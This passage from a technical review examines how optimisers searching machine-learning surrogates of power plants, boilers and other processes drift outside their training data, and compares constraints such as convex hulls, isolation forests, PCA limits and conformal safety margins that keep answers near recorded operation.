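The predicted heat rate fell steadily across the ten solutions as the tolerance loosened, from 8,265 kJ/kWh at 75% to 8,159 at 89%. All ten predictions are below 8,377 kJ/kWh, the lowest value in the earlier gas-turbine records. The lowest prediction is 218 kJ/kWh below that minimum, but the heat-rate network's typical test error was 228 kJ/kWh, so the apparent improvement could easily be a prediction error that the solver selected.

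Power did not follow this pattern. It was 381 MW at a tolerance of 88% and 402 MW at 89%, which is above the turbine's capacity. The jump may occur because the inner problem can vary all nine inputs, including the six that determine power. This leaves the outer problem little to choose except which of several possible inner solutions to accept.

The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. The text and the table of results give a heat rate of 8,159 kJ/kWh for the 402 MW solution, but the abstract and conclusion give 7,542, which does not appear in the table. By the same energy identity, 8,159 corresponds to an efficiency of 44.1% and 7,542 to 47.7%. The first is about one percentage point above the best efficiency in the earlier records, and the second is almost as high as the efficiency of the unconstrained solution that the Mahalanobis constraint was supposed to prevent.

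Another experiment looked for operating points that could tolerate the largest disturbances while keeping efficiency above a target. For all six targets, from 38% to 43%, the solver put compressor discharge pressure at 312 psi, its recorded maximum, and fuel flow between 49.4 and 49.8 lb/s, close to its maximum of 50. These settings amount to running the turbine at or near full load, where it is most efficient. The solver also set weather conditions that operators cannot control, including an air temperature of 29 to 30 °C, because the problem treated all nine inputs as decision variables.

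A percentile tolerance therefore limits how unusual a combination of inputs can be, but it does not ensure that the surrogate is accurate there or that anyone can set those inputs. *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026) keeps the constraint and adds a check on the surrogate's accuracy at the point the solver returns.

This problem is not specific to one type of solver. SNOPT and the interior-point solver used for the combined-cycle plant both use derivatives, while COBYLA, used in the coal study, does not. All three left the data region when box bounds were the only limits on the inputs. A better solver would not have prevented this, because the false optimum was the best point in the problem as the engineers had written it.

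## A heated room and a boiler: gradient-free solvers against ordinary feedback control

The 660 MW coal study needed a gradient-free solver because its XGBoost models have no useful derivatives. Each decision tree in these models splits the input space with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the oxygen setpoint is above 3.2%, and predicts a single value for each resulting region. As Chen, Huang and Zheng (2025) explain in *Optimization of non-smooth functions via differentiable surrogates*, this makes the prediction piecewise constant. Its slope is zero on every flat step and undefined at every jump, so a derivative-based solver has no direction to follow. Many plant simulators also return results without derivatives.

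Engineers can avoid the problem by training a neural network on the same data and following its derivatives. Chen and colleagues tried this on a steel alloy with 15 ingredients, whose proportions had to sum to 1. The network's mean squared error was four times XGBoost's, but its derivatives led to a better recipe, as scored by XGBoost, than any gradient-free search of XGBoost. Two of those searches, particle swarm and simulated annealing, missed the sum constraint by 46% and 54%, so their recipes were mathematically infeasible. *Surrogate gradient methods for data-driven foundry energy consumption optimization* (Chen, Kaufmann and Martin, 2024) also reports that faster optimisation can outweigh the extra model error.

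### How a Nelder-Mead search moves and stalls

With n inputs, Nelder-Mead keeps n + 1 trial points, which form a triangle if there are two inputs. At each step it tries to replace the worst point, w, using the centre c of the others:

1. It reflects the worst point through the centre, to c + (c − w).
2. If that is the best point so far, it tries going twice as far, to c + 2(c − w), and keeps the better of the two.
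3. If the reflected point is poor, it tries a point closer to the centre.
4. If that fails too, it moves every point halfway towards the best one.

The second move, expansion, can take the search far from the data. Each successful expansion stretches the triangle and makes the next step longer. If the surrogate's predictions keep improving beyond the data, the search moves outwards in ever longer steps until it reaches a bound.

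The same rules make the search collapse on a flat step. A port of the solver from the Python library SciPy, documented on cljdoc, creates its first trial points by changing each nonzero input by 5%. Suppose a tree model predicts the same fuel use for every oxygen setpoint between 2.8% and 3.2%, and the search starts at 3.0%. The second point is 3.15%, the reflection is 2.85%, and the point closer to the centre is 3.075%. All four predictions are equal, so the solver keeps halving the distance between its points until it stops, and returns 3.0%. The operator may mistake this for an optimum, although the predicted fuel use was the same at every point the solver tried.

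Nelder-Mead can fail on smooth functions too. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) describes a family of bowl-shaped functions, constructed by McKinnon, on which the solver repeatedly contracts towards a point that is not the minimum. *Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method* (2025) reports that several later variants have convergence proofs, some of which require a sufficient improvement at each step. But those proofs concern the function being searched, so they do not guarantee that a surrogate is accurate.

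### How a population searches

Population-based solvers move many candidates at once. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate has a position x and a velocity v, and remembers p, the best position it has found. The swarm shares g, the best position that any candidate has found. A common form of the update is

v ← a·v + b·r₁(p − x) + d·r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

where a, b and d are constants and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The swarm usually starts scattered across the whole box of permitted inputs, most of which contains no data. If one candidate lands on a prediction that is far too good, its position becomes g and attracts all the others. On a flat step, by contrast, no new position beats the old ones, so p and g stay where they are and the swarm gradually settles around them.

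A genetic algorithm instead combines pairs of good candidates and adds random changes. The offspring can break the correlations in plant data even when both parents are realistic. For example, an offspring may inherit a gas turbine's low-load fuel flow from one parent and its high-load compressor discharge pressure from the other. A derivative-based solver found this same impossible combination for the 395 MW turbine. Simulated annealing moves a single candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse prediction, but less often as the search goes on. This helps it leave a poor local optimum, but can also take it out of the data region.

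### Controlling a room through a surrogate

Anoshin, Tsurkan and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilization of industrial processes with time series machine learning*, compared several of these solvers with a PID controller on a simple task, keeping a simulated room at 23 °C by varying the current in an electric heater. The room's temperature T follows

dT/dt = I²R/C − (k/C)(T − T₀)

where I is the current, R is the heater's resistance (10 Ω), C is a heat capacity that depends on humidity, k sets the rate of heat loss, and T₀ is the outside temperature. The weather data were real measurements. Anoshin and colleagues generated the heater currents artificially and calculated the room temperatures from the equation.

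Their surrogate was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. It took 24 time steps of data and predicted the next five. For each window, the solver looked for a sequence of heater currents that minimised

cost = |T(end of window) − 23|

As in model predictive control, the procedure applied only the first current from each solution, then solved again one step later. It is greedy in time because it solves each window separately, on the assumption that this will give a good result over any longer period.

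### Why the room can stay too hot

An invented example shows what this cost leaves out. Suppose the outside temperature is 3 °C, the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside at each step, and the heater adds h degrees. Then

next T = T − 0.1(T − 3) + h

and an h of 2 holds the room at 23 °C. Here are two five-step plans that start from 23 °C:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
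|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan: heat added | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady plan: temperature (°C) | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Erratic plan: heat added | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Erratic plan: temperature (°C) | 29.0 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 |

Both plans end at 23 °C, so the objective is zero for both and does not favour the steady one. If the solver returns the erratic plan, the controller applies the first move and the room heats up to 29 °C. The cooling was due to come later in the plan, but by then the solver has made a new plan with a later end point.

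The error can persist indefinitely. From 33 °C, the plan 3, 0, 0, 0, 0.32 keeps the room at 33 °C for one more step and still ends at 23 °C. A solver could return that plan every time, leaving the room ten degrees too hot even though every plan had a perfect score. The surrogate in this example is exact and the solver finds a true minimum, so the error comes entirely from the cost function.

It is unclear how often this happened in the study, because it depends on where each search started. Anoshin and colleagues also trained a second network, the optimiser network, to output heater currents directly, and its objective may have differed from the solvers'. Their algorithm scores this network at the end of the window, but their description of its training refers to the temperatures at all five predicted steps. If the training used all five, it rewarded control of the temperature path, which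 the solvers' objective did not.

### The results, and what each method was scored on

| Method | RMSE (°C) | Run time (s) | Temperatures calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser network | 1.15 | 1.46 | Apparently the surrogate |
| PID controller | 1.20 | 0.05 | The physical equation |
| Dual annealing | 2.77 | 1,904.33 | Not stated |
| COBYLA | 3.00 | 56.69 | Not stated |
| Nelder-Mead | 3.27 | 356.80 | Not stated |
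| Powell's method | 10.70 | 31.83 | Not stated |

RMSE is the root-mean-square error relative to 23 °C. Dual annealing is a form of simulated annealing, and Powell's method searches along one direction at a time. PID had less than half the error of the best solver and took a tiny fraction of the time. PID needs no surrogate because it reacts to the measured temperature at every step.

Both solvers would be fast enough for a room that warms and cools over minutes or hours. The test data contain roughly 530 windows, so Nelder-Mead took about 0.7 seconds per window and dual annealing about 3.6 seconds.

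The optimiser network's advantage over PID is harder to accept. Anoshin and colleagues put it at about 10%, but the errors in their table differ by only 4%, and the two errors seem to come from different models of the room. For PID, the team solved the physical equation. For the optimiser network, they describe adding the surrogate's prediction to the data after each move and using it as the starting point for the next. The network's RMSE of 1.15 would then measure how far the surrogate's predicted temperatures were from 23 °C. If the same currents gave different temperatures in the physical equation, the RMSE would not show it.

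The surrogate's mean squared error on the test data was between 0.002 and 0.01 in normalised units, so its typical error was 4% to 10% of one unit. If a unit were a temperature range of 10 °C, the typical error would be 0.4 to 1.0 °C, far more than the 0.05 °C difference between the two methods. The error could also grow as the surrogate builds on its own predictions. Anoshin and colleagues had the physical equation, so they could have checked whether the difference was real by running every method's currents through it.

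The same test would help explain why the solvers did badly. They may have stopped at poor solutions, found good solutions to a poor cost function, or exploited errors in the surrogate, and the study doesn't separate these causes. If the surrogate predicted 23 °C at the end of each window, the solver had met the target in the cost function, and any gap between that prediction and the result of the physical equation would be model error.

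Dual annealing, COBYLA and Nelder-Mead search in very different ways but have similar errors, which suggests a shared cause, such as the cost function or the surrogate. But heating depends on the square of the current, so small changes around zero current have almost no effect, and a local search that starts there could easily stall. The solvers' settings may matter too. SciPy limits Nelder-Mead by default to 200 evaluations per variable, or 1,000 for five heater currents, and Anoshin and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might shorten the run times.

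This surrogate did not require a gradient-free solver, because an LSTM network is differentiable. Anoshin and colleagues used its derivatives to train the optimiser network. A derivative-based solver with an objective covering the whole window would have been a fairer comparison.

The task also gave an optimiser little to do. Someone had already chosen the 23 °C setpoint, so the solvers were competing with PID at holding it, which is the job of the bottom control layer. An economic optimiser would decide whether 21 °C would be cheaper and leave PID to hold the chosen temperature.

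### A simulated boiler in closed loop

A coal boiler offers more scope for optimisation, because its efficiency depends on several settings at once and its metal and brickwork store heat. *Dynamic machine learning-based optimization algorithm to improve boiler efficiency* (Blackburn, Tuttle and colleagues, 2022) compared several recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTM) and several metaheuristic solvers (the family that includes particle swarms and genetic algorithms). It tested the best settings for each pairing in closed loop on a simulated boiler. The best result was a 0.953% improvement over running without the optimiser, worth $991,000 a year. If the saving is all fuel and fuel spending fell by the same percentage, the annual fuel bill would be about $104 million.

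The closed-loop boiler simulation is a stronger test than the room study's, which apparently scored the optimiser network. The boiler solver plans with its network, but the simulated boiler determines what happens next, so a bad prediction reduces the measured gain. The framework also adds to the existing control system instead of replacing it.

The simulator is an approximation. In *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate*, Powell, Fry and colleagues describe the wider project's boiler model, which simplifies the combustion chemistry and treats heat storage in the gas, the pipes and the brick separately. They tuned it to within 4% of an existing boiler's specifications. If the 0.953% comes from the same simulator, it is smaller than that 4% margin, although errors common to the optimised and unoptimised runs would partly cancel.

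A companion study, *Development of novel dynamic machine learning-based optimization of a coal-fired power plant* (Blackburn, Tuttle and colleagues, 2022), tested the value of planning ahead on a boiler whose load kept changing. It ran a particle swarm over the same time intervals with a steady-state network, which ignores stored heat, and with an LSTM network, which accounts for it. Optimising with the LSTM network improved thermal efficiency by up to 4.58% over optimising with the steady-state one.

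This gain is larger than the 0.953% over no optimisation, perhaps because the two studies used different load patterns or because steady-state optimisation does worse than no optimisation while a boiler's load is changing. Both figures are the best results, so a typical gain would be smaller. *Comparison of Dynamic and Steady-State Machine Learning Based Optimization* (2020), an earlier conference abstract by Blackburn, Tuttle and Powell, reports that the team did not compute its results in real time, which a working boiler would require.

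### Rate limits and move penalties

Engineers can restrain an erratic plan in two ways. A rate limit caps the change in a setting from one step to the next, and a move penalty adds a cost for each change. For the invented room, a problem with both would be

minimise Σ(T_t − 23)² + λ Σ(h_t − h_{t−1})²

subject to |h_t − h_{t−1}| ≤ r

The first sum penalises the temperature error at every step, λ weights the penalty for moving the heater, and r is the largest change allowed. With the heater already at 2, the steady plan has a total penalty of zero. The erratic plan's total is about 50 for its temperatures plus 109λ for its moves. Any positive λ would make the steady plan better even if the objective still included only the final temperature.

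A rate limit alone is weaker, because it slows the drift without removing its cause. If h can change by at most 0.5 per step, the first move can raise the room only to 23.5 °C, but the second can raise it to 24.45 °C, and the solver can still find a plan that ends at 23 °C. A limit of 0.5 lb/s per step would still let the gas-turbine optimiser cut its fuel target from 47.4 to 28.56 lb/s in 38 steps, but the slower descent would give operators time to notice that the turbine was not following.

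If the move penalty λ is too large, the optimiser responds slowly to a cold night or a change in load, and may reject a real improvement because it is too far from the current setting. Engineers therefore have to tune λ to suit how quickly the plant needs to respond.

It also matters when the limits are applied. Power Magazine describes systems that apply bounds and ramp-rate limits after training, to filter or adjust a neural network's recommendations. This is simple, but trimming each setting separately can break up a combination that the solver chose as a whole. Suppose a plan raises a boiler's fuel and air flows by 10% each, and the filter allows the full increase in fuel but only 4% more air. The boiler could then run short of air. If the limits are part of the optimisation problem, the solver can account for them when it chooses the settings. Even a simple gradient-free solver can do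 this if its decision variables are the changes in each setting, because the rate limits then become ordinary bounds.

A solver can still plan abrupt moves when every step is scored. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained an LSTM network on about half a million steps from a simulated reactor under ordinary feedback control. They used a derivative-based solver to plan 300 steps for three valves, with a cost based on distance from the target production rate, pressure and composition. The plan moved the valves abruptly, and when they ran it on the simulator, the reactor departed from the predicted path and exceeded its pressure limit.

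To fix this, they penalised unfamiliar sequences of measurements and valve positions. They trained another network to remove noise from recorded sequences, and used the size of its correction as the penalty, since it tends to correct unfamiliar sequences more. With this penalty, the plan reached its targets in about ten hours, faster than the original feedback controllers.

Boney and colleagues also compared solvers on a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. Without the penalty, the derivative-based solver failed completely, while a gradient-free one that repeatedly samples plans and keeps the best scored 10,955. With the penalty, the derivative-based solver scored 12,796 and the gradient-free one 12,967. The gradient-free scores varied by about 3,000, so it is uncertain whether the penalty improved them, but the gradient-free solver was clearly less prone to exploiting the model's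 errors. Boney and colleagues suggest that a more efficient solver is more likely to exploit these errors. If so, a weak solver can make a surrogate look safer than it is.

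## Wine data and seven test functions: comparing constraints that keep answers near the data

A surrogate fitted to laboratory measurements and critics' scores can predict a wine's score from its chemistry. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) searched a neural network of this kind for the chemistry with the highest predicted score. In the data, more acidic wines have a lower pH, as expected, but the solver's answer combined high acidity with high pH. A winemaker probably could not make such a wine, and nothing in the data supports its predicted score. When Shi and colleagues added a data-region constraint, the answer followed the usual relationship between acidity and pH.

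*Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) reports the same failure in engine design. With only box bounds, the best combination of fuel mass and engine speed was in an area with no training data.

The gas-turbine and coal studies each used one type of data-region constraint, so they can't show whether another would have worked better. Shi and colleagues compared six types on problems where they knew the right answer. The types differ in the shape of the region they allow and in how much work the solver must do.

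### Convex hulls and nearest neighbours

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training records:

x = Σ wⱼ x⁽ʲ⁾, with Σ wⱼ = 1 and every wⱼ ≥ 0

Each x⁽ʲ⁾ is a record, and the solver chooses the weights wⱼ along with x. Suppose three wines have acidity and pH, both on a scale from 0 to 1, of (0.1, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1). The two numbers add up to at most 1 for each wine, so the same is true of any weighted average. The solver can choose (0.45, 0.45), which is halfway between the first wine and the last, but not (0.9, 0.9).

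The same argument holds for any linear relationship that every record satisfies. If the flows into and out of a process unit balance in every record, they balance everywhere in the hull. Averaging records can break a curved relationship, however. Suppose a heater warms 1 unit of oil by 10 degrees in one record, using 10 units of heat, and 3 units of oil by 30 degrees in another, using 90. The midpoint of these records has 2 units of oil, a 20-degree rise and 50 units of heat, but warming that much oil by 20 degrees takes only 40.

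The hull needs one extra variable per record. The constraints are linear, so a thousand records are easy to handle, but Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, warn that too many records can require a lot of computation. They also show that the hull should include variables that the solver cannot change. If a fired heater's hull leaves out the weather, the solver can recommend a setting in January that the plant has used only in summer.

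With many inputs, the hull constraint can be too strict. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, cite evidence that with a hundred or more inputs, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. To loosen the constraint, Maragno and colleagues enlarge the hull by a chosen distance.

A nearest-neighbour constraint instead limits the average distance from x to its K closest records. With K = 1, x can be anywhere within a set distance of some record, so the region can follow data of any shape, including separate clusters. But finding the closest records requires a yes-or-no variable for each record, and these variables are much harder for the solver to handle than the hull's weights.

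### Isolation forests

An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the records at random. Each tree picks an input and a random value, divides the records there, and repeats this on each side. Stray records take far fewer splits to isolate than records in a crowded area.

Suppose two inputs rise and fall together on a scale from 0 to 1, except for one stray record in each of the two empty corners. A tree might begin like this:

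1. It splits the square at x₁ = 0.5.
2. On the left, it splits at x₂ = 0.6. The stray record is alone above the line, at a depth of two splits.
3. On the right, it splits at x₂ = 0.4. The other stray record is alone below the line, also at a depth of two.
4. It keeps splitting the two remaining boxes, which contain all the other records.

If the constraint excludes every region that the tree isolates within two splits, it removes both corners and leaves 60% of the square. Suppose a second tree excludes points with x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ > 0.45, and points with x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.15. The allowed share then falls to 52.5%, and further trees can reduce it more.

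Shi and colleagues require a point to be deep enough in every tree, which is stricter than the usual practice of averaging its depth across trees. The allowed region is a union of boxes that can follow the shape of the data. An isolation forest also tends to exclude a stray record that could stretch a convex hull a long way. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each final region of each tree, so the size of the problem depends on the forest and not directly on the number of records.

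### Principal components and latent variables

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the records vary most. If z is the setting in standard deviations from the mean and the columns of P are the k directions that the engineer keeps, the constraint is

‖z − PPᵀz‖² ≤ γ

The left-hand side is the squared distance from z to the flat surface that those directions span. For the pair of inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the main direction is the diagonal. The squared distance from the diagonal is 8 for the setting (+2, −2) and zero for (+2, +2). It is also zero for (+20, +20), so this constraint alone would let the solver go as far along the diagonal as the bounds permit.

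Chemical engineers had a way to prevent this long before the recent work on surrogates. Because plant variables move together, even hundreds of measurements vary in only a few independent ways. PCA summarises them with a few latent variables, t = Pᵀz. A related method, partial least squares (PLS), chooses latent variables that also predict product quality. Engineers can search over the latent variables and convert the answer back into plant settings. These settings follow the correlations in the plant's records. Jaeckle and MacGregor described this approach in 1998 as a way to find operating conditions for a new product from records of existing products.

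Engineers who use latent variables this way limit two quantities. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared distance in the PCA constraint. Hotelling's T² measures how far the setting is from the mean along the surface:

T² = Σ tₐ² / λₐ

where λₐ is the variance of latent variable tₐ in the records. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated only in the directions that the engineer keeps.

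| Setting | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| (+2, +2) | 4.1 | 0 |
| (+20, +20) | 410 | 0 |
| (+2, −2) | 0 | 8 |

A limit on T² rules out (+20, +20), and a limit on SPE rules out (+2, −2). An engineer needs both.

*Comparing Numerical Optimization on Neural Networks Versus Multivariate Predictive Models* (2022), a conference abstract, describes a comparison of two searches on records from a polyolefin plant. One search uses a PLS model, and the other uses a neural network whose inputs are PCA latent variables. The abstract gives no results.

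An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, can fit a curved surface, whereas PCA can fit only a flat one. The autoencoder's reconstruction error serves the same purpose as SPE, and an optimiser can limit or penalise it. Phan and colleagues at IBM used autoencoders this way for system-level production control, and Boney and colleagues' denoising penalty for the simulated reactor works on a similar principle. However, a low reconstruction error does not prove that a setting is close to the recorded data. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same surface as PCA, so it too would reconstruct (+20, +20) perfectly.

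### A distance penalty for boosted trees

The PCA distance can also go into the objective. Mistry, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded*, add it to the prediction of a boosted-tree model such as XGBoost:

minimise trees(x) + λ × SPE(x)

The motivating example is a factory whose records show temperature and the concentration of an additive moving together. It is impossible to tell from the data which of them improves the product, but the fitted model may attribute the improvement to temperature. A solver would then change the temperature alone, and the penalty makes such solutions score worse.

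A large enough prediction error can outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint. At (+2, −2) the penalty is 8λ. If the trees wrongly predict an improvement of 10 there over a setting on the diagonal, the solver will choose (+2, −2) unless λ is above 1.25. The advantage of a penalty is that it lets the solver leave the familiar surface a little when the predicted gain is large.

Mistry and colleagues also solve the problem of flat steps, on which Nelder-Mead stalls. The trees' splits divide the box into cells, and the solver only has to choose the best one. It can't check them all, because a hundred trees of depth 5 have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of final regions, although many of these are impossible.

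The branch-and-bound algorithm discards large parts of the box at once. For each part, it calculates a lower limit on the trees' prediction and the smallest possible penalty separately, then adds them. If the sum is 3.5 and the algorithm has already found a point that scores 3.2, no point in that part can score lower, so the algorithm discards it. Every point in the best cell has the same prediction, so the best point there is the one closest to the familiar surface, where the penalty is smallest.

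### Seven functions and 210 surrogates

Shi and colleagues compared the constraints using seven mathematical test functions with two to ten inputs and known minima. They drew ten datasets of 1,000 points for each function and added random noise to the function values. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network to each of the 70 datasets. They then minimised each of the 210 surrogates with and without the constraints and evaluated the true function at every answer.

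| Constraint | Gap to true optimum closed | Prediction error removed | Better than no constraint (of 210) | Better than the best record (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 194 | 12 |
| One-class SVM | 62.1% | 75.2% | 172 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 62.5% | 173 | 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% | 159 | 3 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 146 | 4 |
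| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% | 95 | 3 |

The percentages are improvements over the same search without a constraint. A one-class SVM (support vector machine) is a classifier that learns a boundary around the data. The last column shows for how many of the 21 pairs of function and model type the solver's answers were, on the published averages, truly better than the training record with the best measured result.

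Most searches of the four-input Powell function took less than two seconds with any constraint except the SVM. With the SVM and a linear surrogate, all ten searches ran for nearly the full hour allowed, and only two proved their answer optimal. With the SVM, a faster approximate method closed 64.3% of the gap but was still slower than the isolation forest.

The best-record column is less encouraging than the others. With a convex hull, the solver's answers beat the best record in only four of the 21 pairs. In the other 17, an engineer would have done better on average by repeating the best past setting, even though that setting was chosen from noisy measurements and so was also subject to the optimiser's curse.

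The type of surrogate also made a large difference. A random forest averages recorded results, so it can't predict anything lower than the lowest result in its training data, but a neural network can. Without any constraint, the random forest gave answers with better true values than the neural network's on six of the seven functions. On four of them, it also did better than the neural network constrained to a convex hull.

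### The best answer was at the centre of the data

Shi and colleagues drew every dataset from a normal distribution centred on the true minimum. Averaging the training inputs, without using the surrogate, would have given an almost perfect answer, so any constraint that kept the solver close to the centre of the data was likely to score well.

The effect is clearest with linear regression, which was used in a third of the 210 instances. Its test R² was between −0.02 and 0.06, so it had learned almost nothing. A linear surrogate has no minimum in the interior, so the solver went to the edge of the region it could search. On the Powell function, whose minimum is 0, the isolation forest still reduced the average true result from 30,014 to 197. The result improved because the edge of the isolation forest's region was near the centre of the data, not because the surrogate had helped. Plant engineers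 usually hope to find the best settings towards the edge of past operation, where such a constraint could exclude them.

The constraints also differed in tightness. The Mahalanobis limit would admit about 95% of the records, while the convex hull admits all of them. Shi and colleagues set the isolation forest's threshold at roughly half the average depth of the training points. They built the nearest-neighbour constraint from only the 10% of records with the best results, so the solver received some information about where good settings were. The ranking therefore reflects these choices as well as the shapes of the regions.

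The PCA test was an especially poor trial of latent-variable methods because Shi and colleagues removed only one direction and set no limit on T². With ten inputs, the solver could go anywhere on a nine-dimensional surface within the input bounds. With two inputs, the surface is a line through the mean of the data, and that line passes very close to the true minimum. On the two-input Peaks function, PCA gave the best average result of any constraint with both the random forest and the neural network.

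Most of the random forests and neural networks had an average test R² between 0.3 and 0.45, but these scores understate how well they fit the true functions. The noise had the same variance as the function, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.5 on the noisy test data. The R² against the true function is therefore about twice the reported value. For example, the random forest's 0.445 on Peaks corresponds to about 0.89, which is a fairly good fit. The noise obscures the most near a minimum, where the true differences between settings are small.

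Shi and colleagues also tried removing the data around the minimum. They drew 1,500 points for each dataset and deleted those within a radius of

r = ½ √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of input i. The isolation forest again gave the best true result in 14 of the 21 pairs. It now beat the best record in 17, partly because the remaining records were worse. On the Beale function, the average best record rose from 2 to 34, where the minimum is 0.

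This is a harder test, because the surrogate has to predict results in a hole in the data. But the hole is at the centre, so averaging the inputs would still work. The experiment does not test cases where the best setting is at the edge of the records or beyond them. On Peaks, the random forest's answer was worse with the isolation forest constraint (−1.92) than with no constraint (−2.39), and the true minimum is −6.55. The constraint may have excluded part of the hole that contained the minimum.

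### A rerun with less noise

Zhu and Burer tested the same seven functions in 37,800 experiments. The standard deviation of their noise was at most a fifth of the function's, and in half of the experiments they sampled the whole box evenly instead of concentrating samples around the minimum. Their surrogates fitted much better than Shi and colleagues' did. On the Powell function, for example, the neural network's average R² was 0.91, compared with 0.39.

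The isolation forest no longer had a clear lead. Zhu and Burer measured the surrogate's error at the solver's answer for each function under each sampling method, which gives 14 cases. The isolation forest's median error was higher than with plain box bounds in four cases and higher than the convex hull's in nine. It did better on location, giving the answer closest to the true optimum, or tied for closest, in nine cases. The true result at the chosen setting matters most to a plant, and neither measure gives it, though Shi and colleagues did report it.

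The isolation forest was also slow on larger problems. With 20 inputs, a single experiment could take more than half an hour. In another test with five or ten inputs, the isolation forest took hours while the other constraints took seconds.

Zhu and Burer propose a convex hull that includes the recorded results as well as the inputs, so the setting the solver chooses and its predicted result must together be a weighted average of records. In their one-input example, the true function is (x − 1.75)² and there are four records, at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The surrogate is a straight line fitted to them, 0.5x − 0.406.

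| Constraint | Chosen x | Predicted result | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hull | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Hull with results | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The ordinary hull allows any x from 1 to 3, so the solver follows the line down to x = 1. The line predicts 0.09 there, but the record at that point has 0.56. The extended hull rejects this prediction because no average of the records gives it, so the solver has to stop at x = 1.37, where the line enters the region the records cover.

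The extended hull gave the lowest median prediction error in 13 of the 14 cases, partly because it makes the predicted optimum an average of recorded results, which can never be better than the best of them. The constraint removes much of the optimism in a forecast, but an engineer can't use the forecast to judge how far the plant could improve on its best recorded result. The true result may still be better than the prediction, as it is in the example.

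Zhu and Burer also set avocado prices in eight US regions using a boosted-tree model of demand. With only a $2 price cap, the solver's prices reached the cap in seven regions, and the predicted weekly profit was $45.84 million. The prediction fell to $39.51 million with box bounds from the records, $38.02 million with a convex hull, and $32.54 million with a hull that included demand. The true profit at these prices is unknown, but average revenue in comparable weeks had been $31.10 million before costs, so the highest prediction is hard to believe.

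### Learned limits, safety margins and local models

Constraint learning means placing a fitted model inside an optimisation problem, often to represent a limit that has no known formula. A data-region constraint does not ensure that the true system satisfies such a limit. Suppose a surrogate predicts product purity and the problem requires at least 99%. If purer product costs more, the solver will usually stop where the predicted purity is exactly 99%. Even if predictions there were too high only as often as too low, the true purity would be below 99% about half the time, and the optimiser's curse raises that share.

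A more accurate surrogate helps. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, maximised networks of many sizes on synthetic data with a known true function. The networks usually overestimated the value of the solver's answer. Among the best combinations of size and accuracy, larger networks overestimated less and led to decisions that were better under the true function. Across the configurations they plotted, the logarithm of the validation error had a correlation of −0.79 with the true value of the decision, so a good validation score was useful but not conclusive evidence of a good decision. Fang and Serra list ensembles of networks, convex hulls and Zhu and Burer's extended hull as ways to reduce the effect of wrong predictions.

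Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a safety margin that varies with the setting. For a lower limit L, their constraint is

ĥ(x) − q × û(x) ≥ L

Here ĥ is the surrogate and û is a second model trained to predict the size of the surrogate's error. Conformal prediction sets q from held-back records so that q × û covers a chosen share of the errors, such as 90%. If L is 50, q is 1.8 and û is 2, the predicted value must be at least 53.6.

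Ovalle and colleagues tested the method on a simulated membrane reactor that makes hydrogen. The solver chose five design and operating variables to minimise cost while keeping the product flow at 50 or more. They solved the problem with 100 random sets of costs and checked each answer with the reactor's differential equations. With the margin, at least 90% of the answers met the true limit for every type of surrogate tested. Single surrogates without a margin never reached 90%. Maragno and colleagues' method, which trains an ensemble of models and requires most of them to satisfy the limit, came close to 90% only with neural networks. The margin made the objective about 7% worse on average than these alternatives did, but when the surrogates were neural networks, the search was about a hundred times faster with the margin than with the ensembles.

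The guarantee assumes that, among settings that truly meet the limit, passing the constraint does not change the chance that the margin covers the error. A solver might break this assumption because it looks for settings with good objective values that only just pass, and some of these may pass because û is too small there. Ovalle and colleagues found that the assumption held approximately in their experiments. Far from the data, however, û is also an extrapolation, so a safety margin does not replace a data-region constraint.

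*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) replaces the single surrogate with a series of local ones. At each step, the algorithm fits a simple model to the records nearest the current point and moves to the best point inside the convex hull of those records. It then selects new neighbours and fits again. Unlike methods with a step-size trust region, it has only the existing records to work from.

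Öztekin and colleagues tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, which has a narrow curved valley, using 100 noisy records. In their formulation, the lowest achievable objective was 0. With a single polynomial fitted to all the records, the solver returned an answer that had an objective of −11,614 and violated the true constraint by 32,293. Over 30 steps, the local models gave 16 answers with a relative test error below 0.15. The true constraint value was within 1 of its limit in 15 of these and off by 5.2 in the other. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of local models, because the solver apparently searched the single polynomial without a convex hull constraint.

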